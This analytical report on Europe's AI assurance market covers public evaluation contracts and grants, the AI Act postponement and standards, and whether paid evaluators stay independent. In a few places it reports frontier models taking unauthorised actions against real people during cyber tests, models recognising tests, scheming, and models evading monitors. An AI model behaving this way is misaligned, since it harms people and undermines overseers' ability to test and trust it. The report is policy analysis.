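AISI does much of its testing itself but also buys from outside, and British procurement notices show that the contracts are unequal. In October 2024 it gave Smarter Society, a small London company, a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for external evaluations. The aim was to "massively increase" the number of evaluations AISI could run. The contract lasted just over five months, and DSIT (2025) published the notice almost a year after the award.

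Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won a later and larger contract in July 2025, worth £5 million, to support AISI's research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of half that amount. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%.

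AISI, a public evaluator, hired SaferAI under an October 2025 contract worth £63,542.92 to review AISI's own methods for assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a single bid and no open competition, "for technical reasons". Skipping open competition is a sensible way to get a specialist's opinion quickly, but it gives rival specialists no chance to bid. If an expert costs £100,000 a year, the fee pays for less than eight months of one person's time.

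Grants provide more funding. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it has since grown to £27 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Canadian and Australian government bodies also contribute, as do foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests.

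If the whole £27 million had gone to the first 60 projects, they would have received £450,000 each on average, but the real average is probably lower because the organisers planned another round. The three projects AISI chose to show the range come from LawZero (the Canadian non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio), economists at Yale and MIT, and physicists at Stanford. Their work may eventually give evaluators better methods, but it does little to support European companies that sell evaluations now. AISI had also announced 20 grants for "systemic safety" in April 2025.

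The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, also backs the Alignment Project. Its own £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to produce mathematical guarantees about how AI will behave in settings such as power grids. This approach is closer to Safe Intelligence's formal verification than to AISI's tests.

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has the clearest commercial purpose of these schemes. The UK government has considered letting firms use the money to test new tools in its AI Adoption Hubs, which would give a start-up something close to a first customer. It is unclear how much of the fund had reached assurance firms by late 2026, so it is too early to credit it with any effect on the market.

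### How far the money goes

If all six lots of the AI Office's tender run for three years, one year of work costs:

$$\frac{€9.08\text{ million}}{3}\approx€3.0\text{ million}$$

White Circle's $60 million Series A (about €52 million at $1.15 to the euro) would pay for around 17 such years. Even AISI's single contract with Rethink Priorities is worth almost two-thirds of the budget for all six lots, at €1.15 to the pound.

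The British government gave AISI's predecessor £100 million of initial funding in 2023, and the institute has received more since. Spread over four years, that first sum alone would come to £25 million a year, more than nine times the annual value of the tender. This comparison slightly understates the AI Office's resources, because the office also has its own staff and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, including two researchers from ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). But the AI Office has much less money than AISI to use its powers over developers, which AISI lacks.

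European governments can find more money than the AI Office tender offers when they want to. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that a planned public-private laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, will start with over €1 billion. The whole tender is worth less than 1% of that.

The lab also weakens the argument that public bodies are neutral examiners. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, warned in 2025 that governments may hesitate to enforce the law against AI companies they are investing in. Once the lab has a model to release, the EU will have to examine a developer that European governments helped create.

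### Do public institutes crowd out private firms?

Crowding out happens when public spending replaces private business instead of adding to it. A developer that gets a respected evaluation from AISI for free may see no reason to pay Apollo Research for a similar one. AISI also recruits from the small group of people who can do this work, and UK assurance firms already report trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills.

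Public facilities could also provide services that private laboratories might otherwise have sold. In 2024 the European Commission invited proposals for test procedures and tools for future "Union Testing Facilities". The facilities would help national authorities check whether AI systems already on sale comply with the AI Act, and would give the authorities technical advice.

Public evaluation could also help private assurance firms. A company that expects an official to test its hiring software has a good reason to pay someone to test it first. Public institutes also train people who may later start or join firms, and they can be demanding early customers. Zenner complained that public authorities are losing technical experts to technology companies, which pay better. If he is right, private firms take more experts from public bodies than they lose to them.

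Public bodies can also help by defining what makes an evaluator competent. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Those teams could take work from firms like Apollo if they were made up of officials, but the AI Office would probably need contractors to staff them.

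The evidence so far suggests that AISI has done little to crowd out companies that sell monitoring to businesses. White Circle and Geordie AI raised money while AISI was expanding, and AISI doesn't sell protection for a bank's chatbot. Frontier evaluators are more exposed because AISI studies the same few models. Even in that field, 18 bids for one contract suggest that many organisations see AISI as a customer.

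A stronger objection is that public testers are not necessarily better placed than private ones. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after getting access late. Public testing can also cause harm. During AISI's cyber tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute then changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Even when a government evaluates a model first, a second evaluation by an outside firm is worthwhile.

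### Slow purchases and small contracts

Bids for the AI Office's tender were due on 25 August 2025. FAR.AI announced its contract more than five months after that deadline. Capgemini announced its own more than 14 months after the deadline, when the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for three months. By comparison, White Circle went from its seed round to its Series A in less than seven months.

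The delay matters because tests become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's models have now beaten AISI's hardest hacking test, so the institute needs a harder one to tell the next models apart. A contractor that spent its first year perfecting a fixed set of questions could deliver a test that every new model passes. The Commission has partly allowed for this by including on-demand work and regular briefings, which let it change direction without starting a new tender.

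Bidding is expensive too. If each of the 18 bids for AISI's £5 million contract cost £10,000 to prepare, the 17 losers spent £170,000 in total. A consultancy can spread such losses over hundreds of tenders, but a start-up that loses two or three in a row has wasted time it needed for its product. Small direct contracts like SaferAI's avoid this problem, but they reduce competition.

Winning a contract may not be enough to sustain a company either. At the announced budget, Lot 1 pays €600,000 a year to three partners and three subcontractors. An equal split would give each of them €100,000, enough for about one specialist. The organisations must therefore have other income, and where that income is charitable, donors are in effect subsidising the regulator. The Commission also keeps the tests that contractors write for it private, so a firm can't easily sell them as a product to other customers,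 as a software company normally would.

Supporters of public funding can reply that these complaints concern the size and terms of the contracts. The money in AISI's agreement with Rethink Priorities would pay for one specialist at £125,000 a year for 40 years, or a team of ten for four years. A few contracts of that size, lasting long enough for people to build careers on them, could support several European evaluators. Governments could also let contractors keep the general software they write and withhold only the dangerous questions.

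But money is a constraint. Zenner described most EU member states as "almost broke" and expected those with budget problems to put AI innovation ahead of regulation. Investors have put far more money into companies that protect businesses from their own AI than the Commission has put into testing the underlying models.

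## Whether the AI Act has produced paying customers

People who expect regulation to create the market for AI assurance used to point to 2 August 2026, when companies selling AI for hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses would have to comply with the AI Act and many would need help. Nine days before that date, the EU published a regulation postponing the deadline. The customers with the strongest legal reason to buy assurance therefore don't have to comply yet, and most of the evidence about demand is indirect.

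### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if preparations are late again.

EU legislators said they postponed the original date because standards, official guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule, and keeping the date would have risked a significant increase in costs. This is plausible, since a company that built its compliance file in early 2026 had to guess what the standards would require and might have had to pay for the same work again once they came out.

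The change also became law very late. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Until then, cautious companies had some reason to keep preparing for August, so a compliance platform's sales in the first half of 2026 are a poor guide to its later sales.

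Other parts of the amendment could reduce demand even after the new dates. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without new certification until it significantly changes the design. The Dutch company that ranks job applicants could launch its software in November 2027 and still not need a conformity assessment in December. Software built on language models changes so often that few companies could rely on this exemption for long, but the maker of an X-ray device with fixed software might do so for years.

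The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only makes a lift more energy-efficient doesn't qualify, unless its failure would put people in danger. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified form of quality management that the original Act reserved for the smallest.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she complains that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The changes do affect assurance companies, though, because they leave fewer systems to check and less paperwork to sell for each one.

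### One standard and few authorities

In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Their first finished standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July.

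The standard could not provide a presumption of compliance until the EU cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert dates the legal effect of that citation to 14 October 2026. BSI was already advertising the British edition in July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", so customers who bought help with the standard then for that reason did so about three months before the presumption took effect.

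EN 18286 is the first standard that gives assurance firms a service to sell and has a defined legal effect under the AI Act's high-risk rules. An auditor can check whether a company has assigned responsibilities, controls changes and keeps proper records. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, even without a certificate, but may want one to show its customers.

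The standard doesn't cover the technical requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, so the seller of a face-recognition system can't use it to avoid a notified body. The other standards were still in development in late October. Companies that sell compliance platforms can now build their quality management features around a final text, but they still have to guess at many of the other requirements.

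National authorities were late as well. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint two kinds: a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves and supervises notified bodies. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute counted:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities appointed | 9 |
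| Proposals, announcements or one appointment | 12 |
| Neither appointed | 6 |

The nine included Italy, Ireland and Denmark. Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, were in the middle group. Germany's cabinet had adopted a draft law in February, but it still had to pass both chambers of parliament. More states have probably acted since June.

The missing authorities affect even companies that assess themselves. The Dutch CV company buys a compliance platform partly because an official may ask to see its file. In April 2026 the Netherlands was still publishing draft legislation to decide which authority would make that request.

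### How many assessors will be ready

Member states have probably designated very few notified bodies under the AI Act, if any. In June only nine states had appointed an authority to designate them, and Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, thought designation procedures might not begin until early 2027.

Team-NB points out that the procedures need further EU and national legislation first. If they begin between January and the end of March 2027, 16 to 19 months will remain before the rules for medical devices apply on 2 August 2028. In that time, authorities must designate the assessors, and the assessors must then examine the devices. If designation took a year, four to seven months would be left for the examinations. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and adds that late standards will make each assessment more complex.

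Its members have a commercial interest in quick designation, but they have experience of earlier product laws that went through the same process. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* likewise reported that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that approve assessors.

Team-NB was commenting on a provisional deal. The final text eases the problem by temporarily letting Team-NB's members assess the AI in medical devices without an AI Act designation, under certain conditions. The authorities that approve these members under device law can also handle their applications for AI Act designation, unless a member state chooses another authority. Germany's certifiers therefore may not have to wait for the country's new AI authority.

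Assessors could still have to stop work, because this temporary power runs out in late January 2028. An assessor that applied in early 2027 and waited a year would be designated at about that time. If it waited longer, it could be unable to work for part of the last six months before the deadline, when manufacturers would probably need it most.

A queue for assessors would be good evidence that the law creates demand, since manufacturers wouldn't wait months for a service they didn't need. AI start-ups would earn little from that demand, though, because most of the fees would go to established certifiers.

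### What companies have a reason to buy now

The postponement left a good deal of the AI Act in force. European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, eight of which the EU has prohibited since February 2025. The parts of the law differ greatly in how much outside help they call for:

| Rule | Applies from | What a company might buy |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Legal advice |
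| Support for staff's AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in 2026 | Training |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Outside evaluation |
| Telling customers that they are using a chatbot | August 2026 | Very little |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent | December 2026 | Safeguards and monitoring |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2027 | Compliance software, testing, some outside assessment |
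| High-risk AI in products | August 2028 | Outside assessment, testing |

Most of the rules already in force lead only to small or one-off purchases. For example, the EU bans companies from reading employees' emotions from their faces at work, with narrow exceptions. A company affected by the ban needs legal advice and has to stop the practice, but it doesn't need a subscription. The largest recurring purchases depend on the two dates that moved.

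Changes to the law can also quickly reduce the demand it created, as with AI literacy training. The original Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The amended version only requires them to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Consultancies can still sell courses, but they can no longer say that the law sets a level every employee must reach.

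Banks are a useful test of demand because they score borrowers, which is a high-risk use, and they are used to paying for compliance. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad of the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk systems. They are probably not in a hurry to spend. But they may be using the time to prepare properly, and a bank that had already hired a consultant would have little reason to cancel the whole project.

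The clearest sale connected with the Act is still Owkin's purchase of Geordie AI's software, partly to reassure pharmaceutical customers. The Act influenced that sale through another company's purchasing department, and this can happen before any official deadline. A large customer can ask for evidence in 2026 because it signs contracts that will still be running in 2028.

The size of the eventual market depends on what compliance costs. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives the Commission's estimate as €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. It is unclear how much of this would go to outsiders. If it were a third, each system would bring them about €8,000 to €13,500. An assurance firm with 50 employees and costs of €5 million a year would then need the outside spending on roughly 370 to 630 systems every year:

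$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{13{,}500}\approx 370\qquad\qquad\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000}\approx 630$$

That is possible for a software company with customers across the EU, but it limits how many competitors the market can support. A firm that sells updates and monitoring would need fewer new customers each year than one that only prepares the initial file.

Free official tools that compete with compliance platforms have begun to appear. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that organisations required to carry out this assessment will have to use the final version.

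It is much harder to establish whether any compliance platforms lost customers, closed or changed their products because of the delay itself. Private start-ups rarely publish their revenue, and a firm that is raising money has reason to describe a postponement as an opportunity. White Circle raised $60 million more than four months after the postponement became law, so its investors were evidently not put off. But customers can need White Circle's product whether or not their systems are high-risk, so its success is weak evidence of how a platform that sells AI Act paperwork would fare.

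### General-purpose models since August 2026

The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so a €3 million outside evaluation would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that fine by half a percentage point.

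This gives developers a reason to hire evaluators only if they think the Commission is likely to catch them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Sending each of six developers a team as large as Apollo Research's at OpenAI would occupy the whole unit.

The Act also has less force before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the attack on Hugging Face hard to fit into the Act, which generally exempts pre-release testing. If the exemption covers such cases, developers have little legal reason to pay outsiders to examine models before release, the period that worries Apollo most.

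Uuk reports that the Commission has nonetheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

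Three European policy organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament signed an open letter asking the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations. If it did more checking, evaluators could get work from the Commission as well as from developers.

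The most prominent recent hiring of outside evaluators is OpenAI's pilot with Apollo and three American organisations. It began after the Commission had gained its powers, but it also followed the Hugging Face attack and Sam Altman's public pledge, which explain the timing better. Apollo was already testing models for the major developers in 2025, and the pilot's access to unreleased models goes beyond what European rules clearly require. Pressure from Brussels may have made OpenAI more willing, but it would be a mistake to credit the Act with the pilot.

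A formal investigation could change this, because a developer that has to convince the Commission that its safeguards work would benefit from a report by someone the Commission trusts. The developer's lawyers would probably want that report before replying to the Commission.

### Does the delay starve the firms or help them?

Suppose a compliance start-up had raised €6 million and was spending €250,000 a month, so it could last two years without revenue. If it had expected sales to rise sharply in August 2026, it now has to survive another 16 months, at a cost of €4 million. It could lay off staff, raise more money on worse terms, or look for customers who need something other than AI Act compliance. An established certifier such as BSI can keep earning money from its other work.

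Customers also have good reasons to wait. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can relax for products that already face equivalent rules, and it must give the manufacturers of those products guidance by 1 August 2027. A medical device maker that buys a full compliance programme in 2026 may pay for work it turns out not to need. Some companies will also hope for a second postponement.

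A more optimistic reading is that the delay helped the market avoid a bad start in August 2026. Customers would have had to comply without the technical standards and, in some countries, without an authority to consult. Many would have bought whatever produced the paperwork fastest. With the extra time, platforms can build on finished standards and certifiers can get their designations. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, argues that Europe's delay "didn't delay the duty to prove what your AI does". The article's evidence includes the agenda of a September meeting of the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, covering enforcement priorities, recent incidents and checks on products before sale. The agenda shows that officials are preparing to enforce the law, but it won't persuade many finance directors to spend money.

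Each reading is probably right about some firms. Certifiers and well-funded software companies can use the time, while small platforms that sell little except AI Act compliance are the most likely to run out of money. If many of these platforms fail, the remaining companies will face less competition in December 2027, and customers may pay more.

Weak sales in late 2026 would not show that the AI Act has failed to produce paying customers, because a provider of hiring software that needs nine months to prepare can start in March 2027 and still meet the December deadline. Sales to such companies should rise noticeably by the spring or summer of 2027. If sales are still flat in the autumn, the companies either expect another delay or plan to do the work themselves.

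Comparing a supplier's sales to companies covered by the Act with its sales to similar companies outside it would give better evidence than the supplier's total growth, which also reflects the general spread of AI. Suppose its sales to EU providers of hiring and credit-scoring software grew by 60% in 2027, while its sales to similar companies that operate only in Britain grew by 20%. The Act could plausibly explain most of the difference. If both grew by 60%, the Act would look much less important.

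Renewal rates would also help show whether the AI Act has produced paying customers. A customer that bought a one-year subscription in early 2026 only because of the August deadline could cancel it in early 2027 without breaking the high-risk rules. If most such customers renewed, they must have found the product useful for something else or decided that starting again later would cost more.

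## Whether evaluators can be independent of those who pay them

A company that buys a test because a law or a public promise requires one may mainly want to pass. It then has a reason to look for a lenient tester, and in most of the AI assurance market it can choose any tester it likes.

The objection to evaluators who depend on their customers' fees is that they have a reason to be lenient. A developer chooses who evaluates its models, pays for the work and decides what the evaluator can see. If it dislikes the report, it can hire somebody else next time, or nobody if no law requires a test. An evaluator who wants more work might therefore pick an easier test, drop a question that the developer resists, or describe a bad result mildly. This can happen without anyone lying, because evaluating a model involves many judgement calls that an honest person could make either way.

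*Frontier AI Auditing* supports most of this argument. It came from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier models. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The paper points out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and that evaluators need their cooperation to see the next model, which may discourage unwelcome findings. Its many authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and SaferAI, so some of them face the problem the paper describes.

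The claim that a developer can take its business elsewhere is the weakest part of the objection. AVERI's group estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, 15 to 20 of them at Apollo. A developer that dropped Apollo would have trouble finding another firm with as much experience testing models for scheming, though it could still decide to do without one.

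Reputation also pulls against leniency, because a report from an evaluator known to be soft is worth little. Suppose an evaluator earns €2 million a year from each of four developers, and a harsh report makes the developer concerned 20 percentage points more likely to leave. The harsh report then costs the evaluator €400,000 on average. If it softens the report and this comes to light, it loses all four customers, worth €8 million. Softening pays unless the chance of exposure is above:

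$$\frac{0.2\times 2{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000}=5\%$$

Readers of a confidential evaluation can rarely check it, so the real chance of exposure could well be lower than that.

An evaluator can have financial ties to a developer besides fees. People at one company may own shares in the other, or the developer may fund grants that the evaluator receives or hands out. These ties give different kinds of influence, and European organisations have ties of each type.

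### Fees: Apollo Research

Apollo Research sells evaluations to the companies whose models it tests. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out how it tries to stay independent of them. It generally asks for a market-rate fee, and it refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its results. Apart from these fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer stays out of that developer's evaluation.

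These rules deal well with shares and grants but do less about fees, since they don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one customer. In other professions, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees commonly counts as a threat to the firm's independence. AVERI's group doubts that evaluators of frontier models can meet such a limit, because there are so few developers. If every developer paid the same fees, an evaluator would need at least seven as clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%.

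Income from other customers would make Apollo less dependent on any one developer. If four developers each paid it €1 million a year, Apollo would need about €2.7 million from elsewhere for each developer's share of its income to fall to 15%. Sales of Watcher, its monitoring tool, could eventually provide that.

But Watcher could create a new conflict of interest if developers bought it too. The claims Apollo is examining at OpenAI include one that monitors would detect a model's reasoning about subversion. If OpenAI used Watcher, Apollo would be judging a product it had sold. There is no sign that OpenAI uses it, and Apollo has set up a separate product team. A milder conflict already exists, because Apollo worked with OpenAI on research that tested OpenAI's training against scheming, and it is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion.

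Apollo's other safeguard is its board. When it became a company in January 2026, Apollo Research reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. The board had only three seats at the time, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo. The other directors have to balance profit against the company's purpose, but a mission director has a mandate to put the mission first, and so could vote to publish a damaging finding even if Apollo would probably lose the customer.

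The mission directors would have only one of three votes, or two of six once the board grows, so the other directors could outvote them if they agreed. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto and does not explain who can remove a mission director, though Apollo said it was working on further safeguards. The seats mainly protect Apollo from its investors. They would help against pressure from a developer only if the dispute reached the board, and most leniency would occur in decisions too small to reach it.

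There is no public evidence that Apollo Research has been lenient with a customer, and some evidence that it hasn't. It advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. After working with OpenAI in 2025, it reported that the new training reduced scheming without eliminating it, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the results. In December 2026 it publicly criticised OpenAI less than three weeks after announcing a pilot with the company. However, developers have had a say in what Apollo can publish, so the public record would probably look much the same if it had softened a few other reports.

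Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent either. A small evaluator with charitable funding probably depends on a developer more for access than for money. Transluce, one of the American organisations in OpenAI's pilot, accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and a place to work. Yet OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. The two also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce could lose that work if the relationship worsens. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's restrictions on confidential information and internal models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee.

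### Shares: White Circle and its backers

Many experts on frontier AI own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there. Most of these companies have long been private, which makes the shares hard to sell at short notice. AVERI's group would bar the leader of an audit from directly owning shares in the audited company, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Apollo's stricter rule excludes everyone with a financial interest. In a field this small, strict rules can exclude the people who best understand how a particular developer works.

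White Circle has the opposite tie, because employees of AI developers own part of the company that checks their employers' models. The Next Web names Romain Huet of OpenAI, Durk Kingma of Anthropic, Paige Bailey of Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample of Mistral among White Circle's seed investors, and describes all four investments as personal.

Such investors would probably gain more from protecting their employer than from helping White Circle. Suppose one of them owns €100,000 of White Circle and €5 million of the developer that employs them. If White Circle published a study that embarrassed the developer, raising White Circle's value by 20% and cutting the developer's by 1%, the investor would gain €20,000 and lose €50,000. But a small shareholder has few ways to stop the study. The firms that led White Circle's two funding rounds are much more likely to have a board seat or a veto,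 and none of them builds models.

White Circle has so far shown no sign of such pressure. Its KillBench study reported bias in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the company publicised it alongside the announcement that named these investors. Its income comes from businesses that use the models, so a developer that disliked the study couldn't retaliate by cancelling a contract.

An evaluator whose owners hope to sell it to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if the developer owns no shares in it yet. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Apollo's published rules cover investments by developers but do not mention takeover talks.

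### Grants: the Alignment Project

AISI tests OpenAI's models and also runs the Alignment Project, which gets about 21% of its funding (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. Other contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

OpenAI would have little leverage over what AISI publishes if it threatened to stop giving. AISI has about £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so OpenAI's whole contribution equals about 8% of one year's funding. The money also pays for outside researchers rather than AISI's own tests. AISI later reported that OpenAI's models had beaten its hardest hacking test, which suggests it was not protecting a donor. AISI's dependence on developers for early access to their models is a more serious weakness.

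Donors are more likely to influence which questions researchers study. A developer might prefer research that makes its models easier to control, rather than research into whether it should build them at all. UK AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it mentions no role for donors. There is no evidence that OpenAI influenced the choice of projects. AISI could easily settle the question by publishing the terms on which it accepts developers' money.

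Such doubts matter to UK AISI because its authority rests partly on having no stake in the result. It says that third-party evaluations get their legitimacy from being independent and free of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

AVERI is in a similar position. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI wants those employees' companies to face more scrutiny, so the donations look like support for its cause rather than an attempt to buy leniency.

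### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. They also may not do anything else that compromises their judgement, particularly consultancy. The body must have written procedures to protect its impartiality and appropriate liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. A national authority checks these requirements before designating a body and can later withdraw the designation.

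The consultancy rule matters for European start-ups because a firm that helps a company prepare its system for assessment cannot then act as the notified body for that system. But the provider can still choose any qualified notified body and pays it directly, and Article 31 of the Act sets no limit on how much of a body's income may come from one customer.

The Code of Practice is much looser. It requires evaluators of general-purpose models to be independent, but developers choose their own evaluators, who need neither approval from an authority nor liability insurance. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, developers report to the AI Office on the measures they have taken, so officials could object to a poor choice of evaluator, though usually only after the evaluator has finished. Companies that certify face-recognition software therefore face stricter rules than those that look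 for signs that a frontier model might escape human control.

### The PIP breast implants

Article 31 resembles the rules for medical devices, which failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was PIP's notified body from 1997. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company collapsed, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

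TÜV Rheinland's job was to examine PIP's quality system and the documents describing the implants' design, and to return for regular inspections. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The paperwork described an acceptable product, but PIP was selling a different one. Mas told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came.

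Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or look at business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that the rules on notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

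National courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no evidence that obliged it to investigate. In a separate case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages for breaking its duties under device law. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. More than a decade after the fraud came to light, an injured patient's chances therefore depended heavily on where the case was heard.

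The EU tightened the law in stages. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits and introduced stricter supervision of notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples from the factory. For the riskiest devices, inspectors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a manufacturer made or bought match the number of devices it finished, a check that could have exposed PIP. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application, the other notified bodies are informed.

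The case is stronger evidence that shallow checks are dangerous than that customers can buy leniency, because PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and no court found that TÜV Rheinland had knowingly protected a customer. Still, a certifier that competes for customers has little reason to do expensive checks that the law doesn't require and its competitors skip.

The AI Act adopts only some of these lessons. Its procedure for biometric systems lets notified bodies test the system and requires periodic audits, but none of the audits has to be unannounced. Evaluators of frontier models face a risk similar to TÜV Rheinland's. AVERI's group recommends checking that the developer released the same model, in the same configuration, that the evaluator tested. Evaluators could also compare a developer's total use of computing power with the training runs it has declared, much as device inspectors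 now compare the quantity of silicone with the number of implants.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet possible, according to the paper.

### Does it matter who pays?

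Defenders of paid evaluators can point out that companies pay for most of their own audits, including financial audits, and that car owners pay for roadworthiness tests. Nobody would rely on these checks if payment always corrupted the results.

Credit ratings provide an unusually direct test because Standard & Poor's changed who paid it. The agency charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After the switch, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's, and the rise was limited to bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or were of lower quality.

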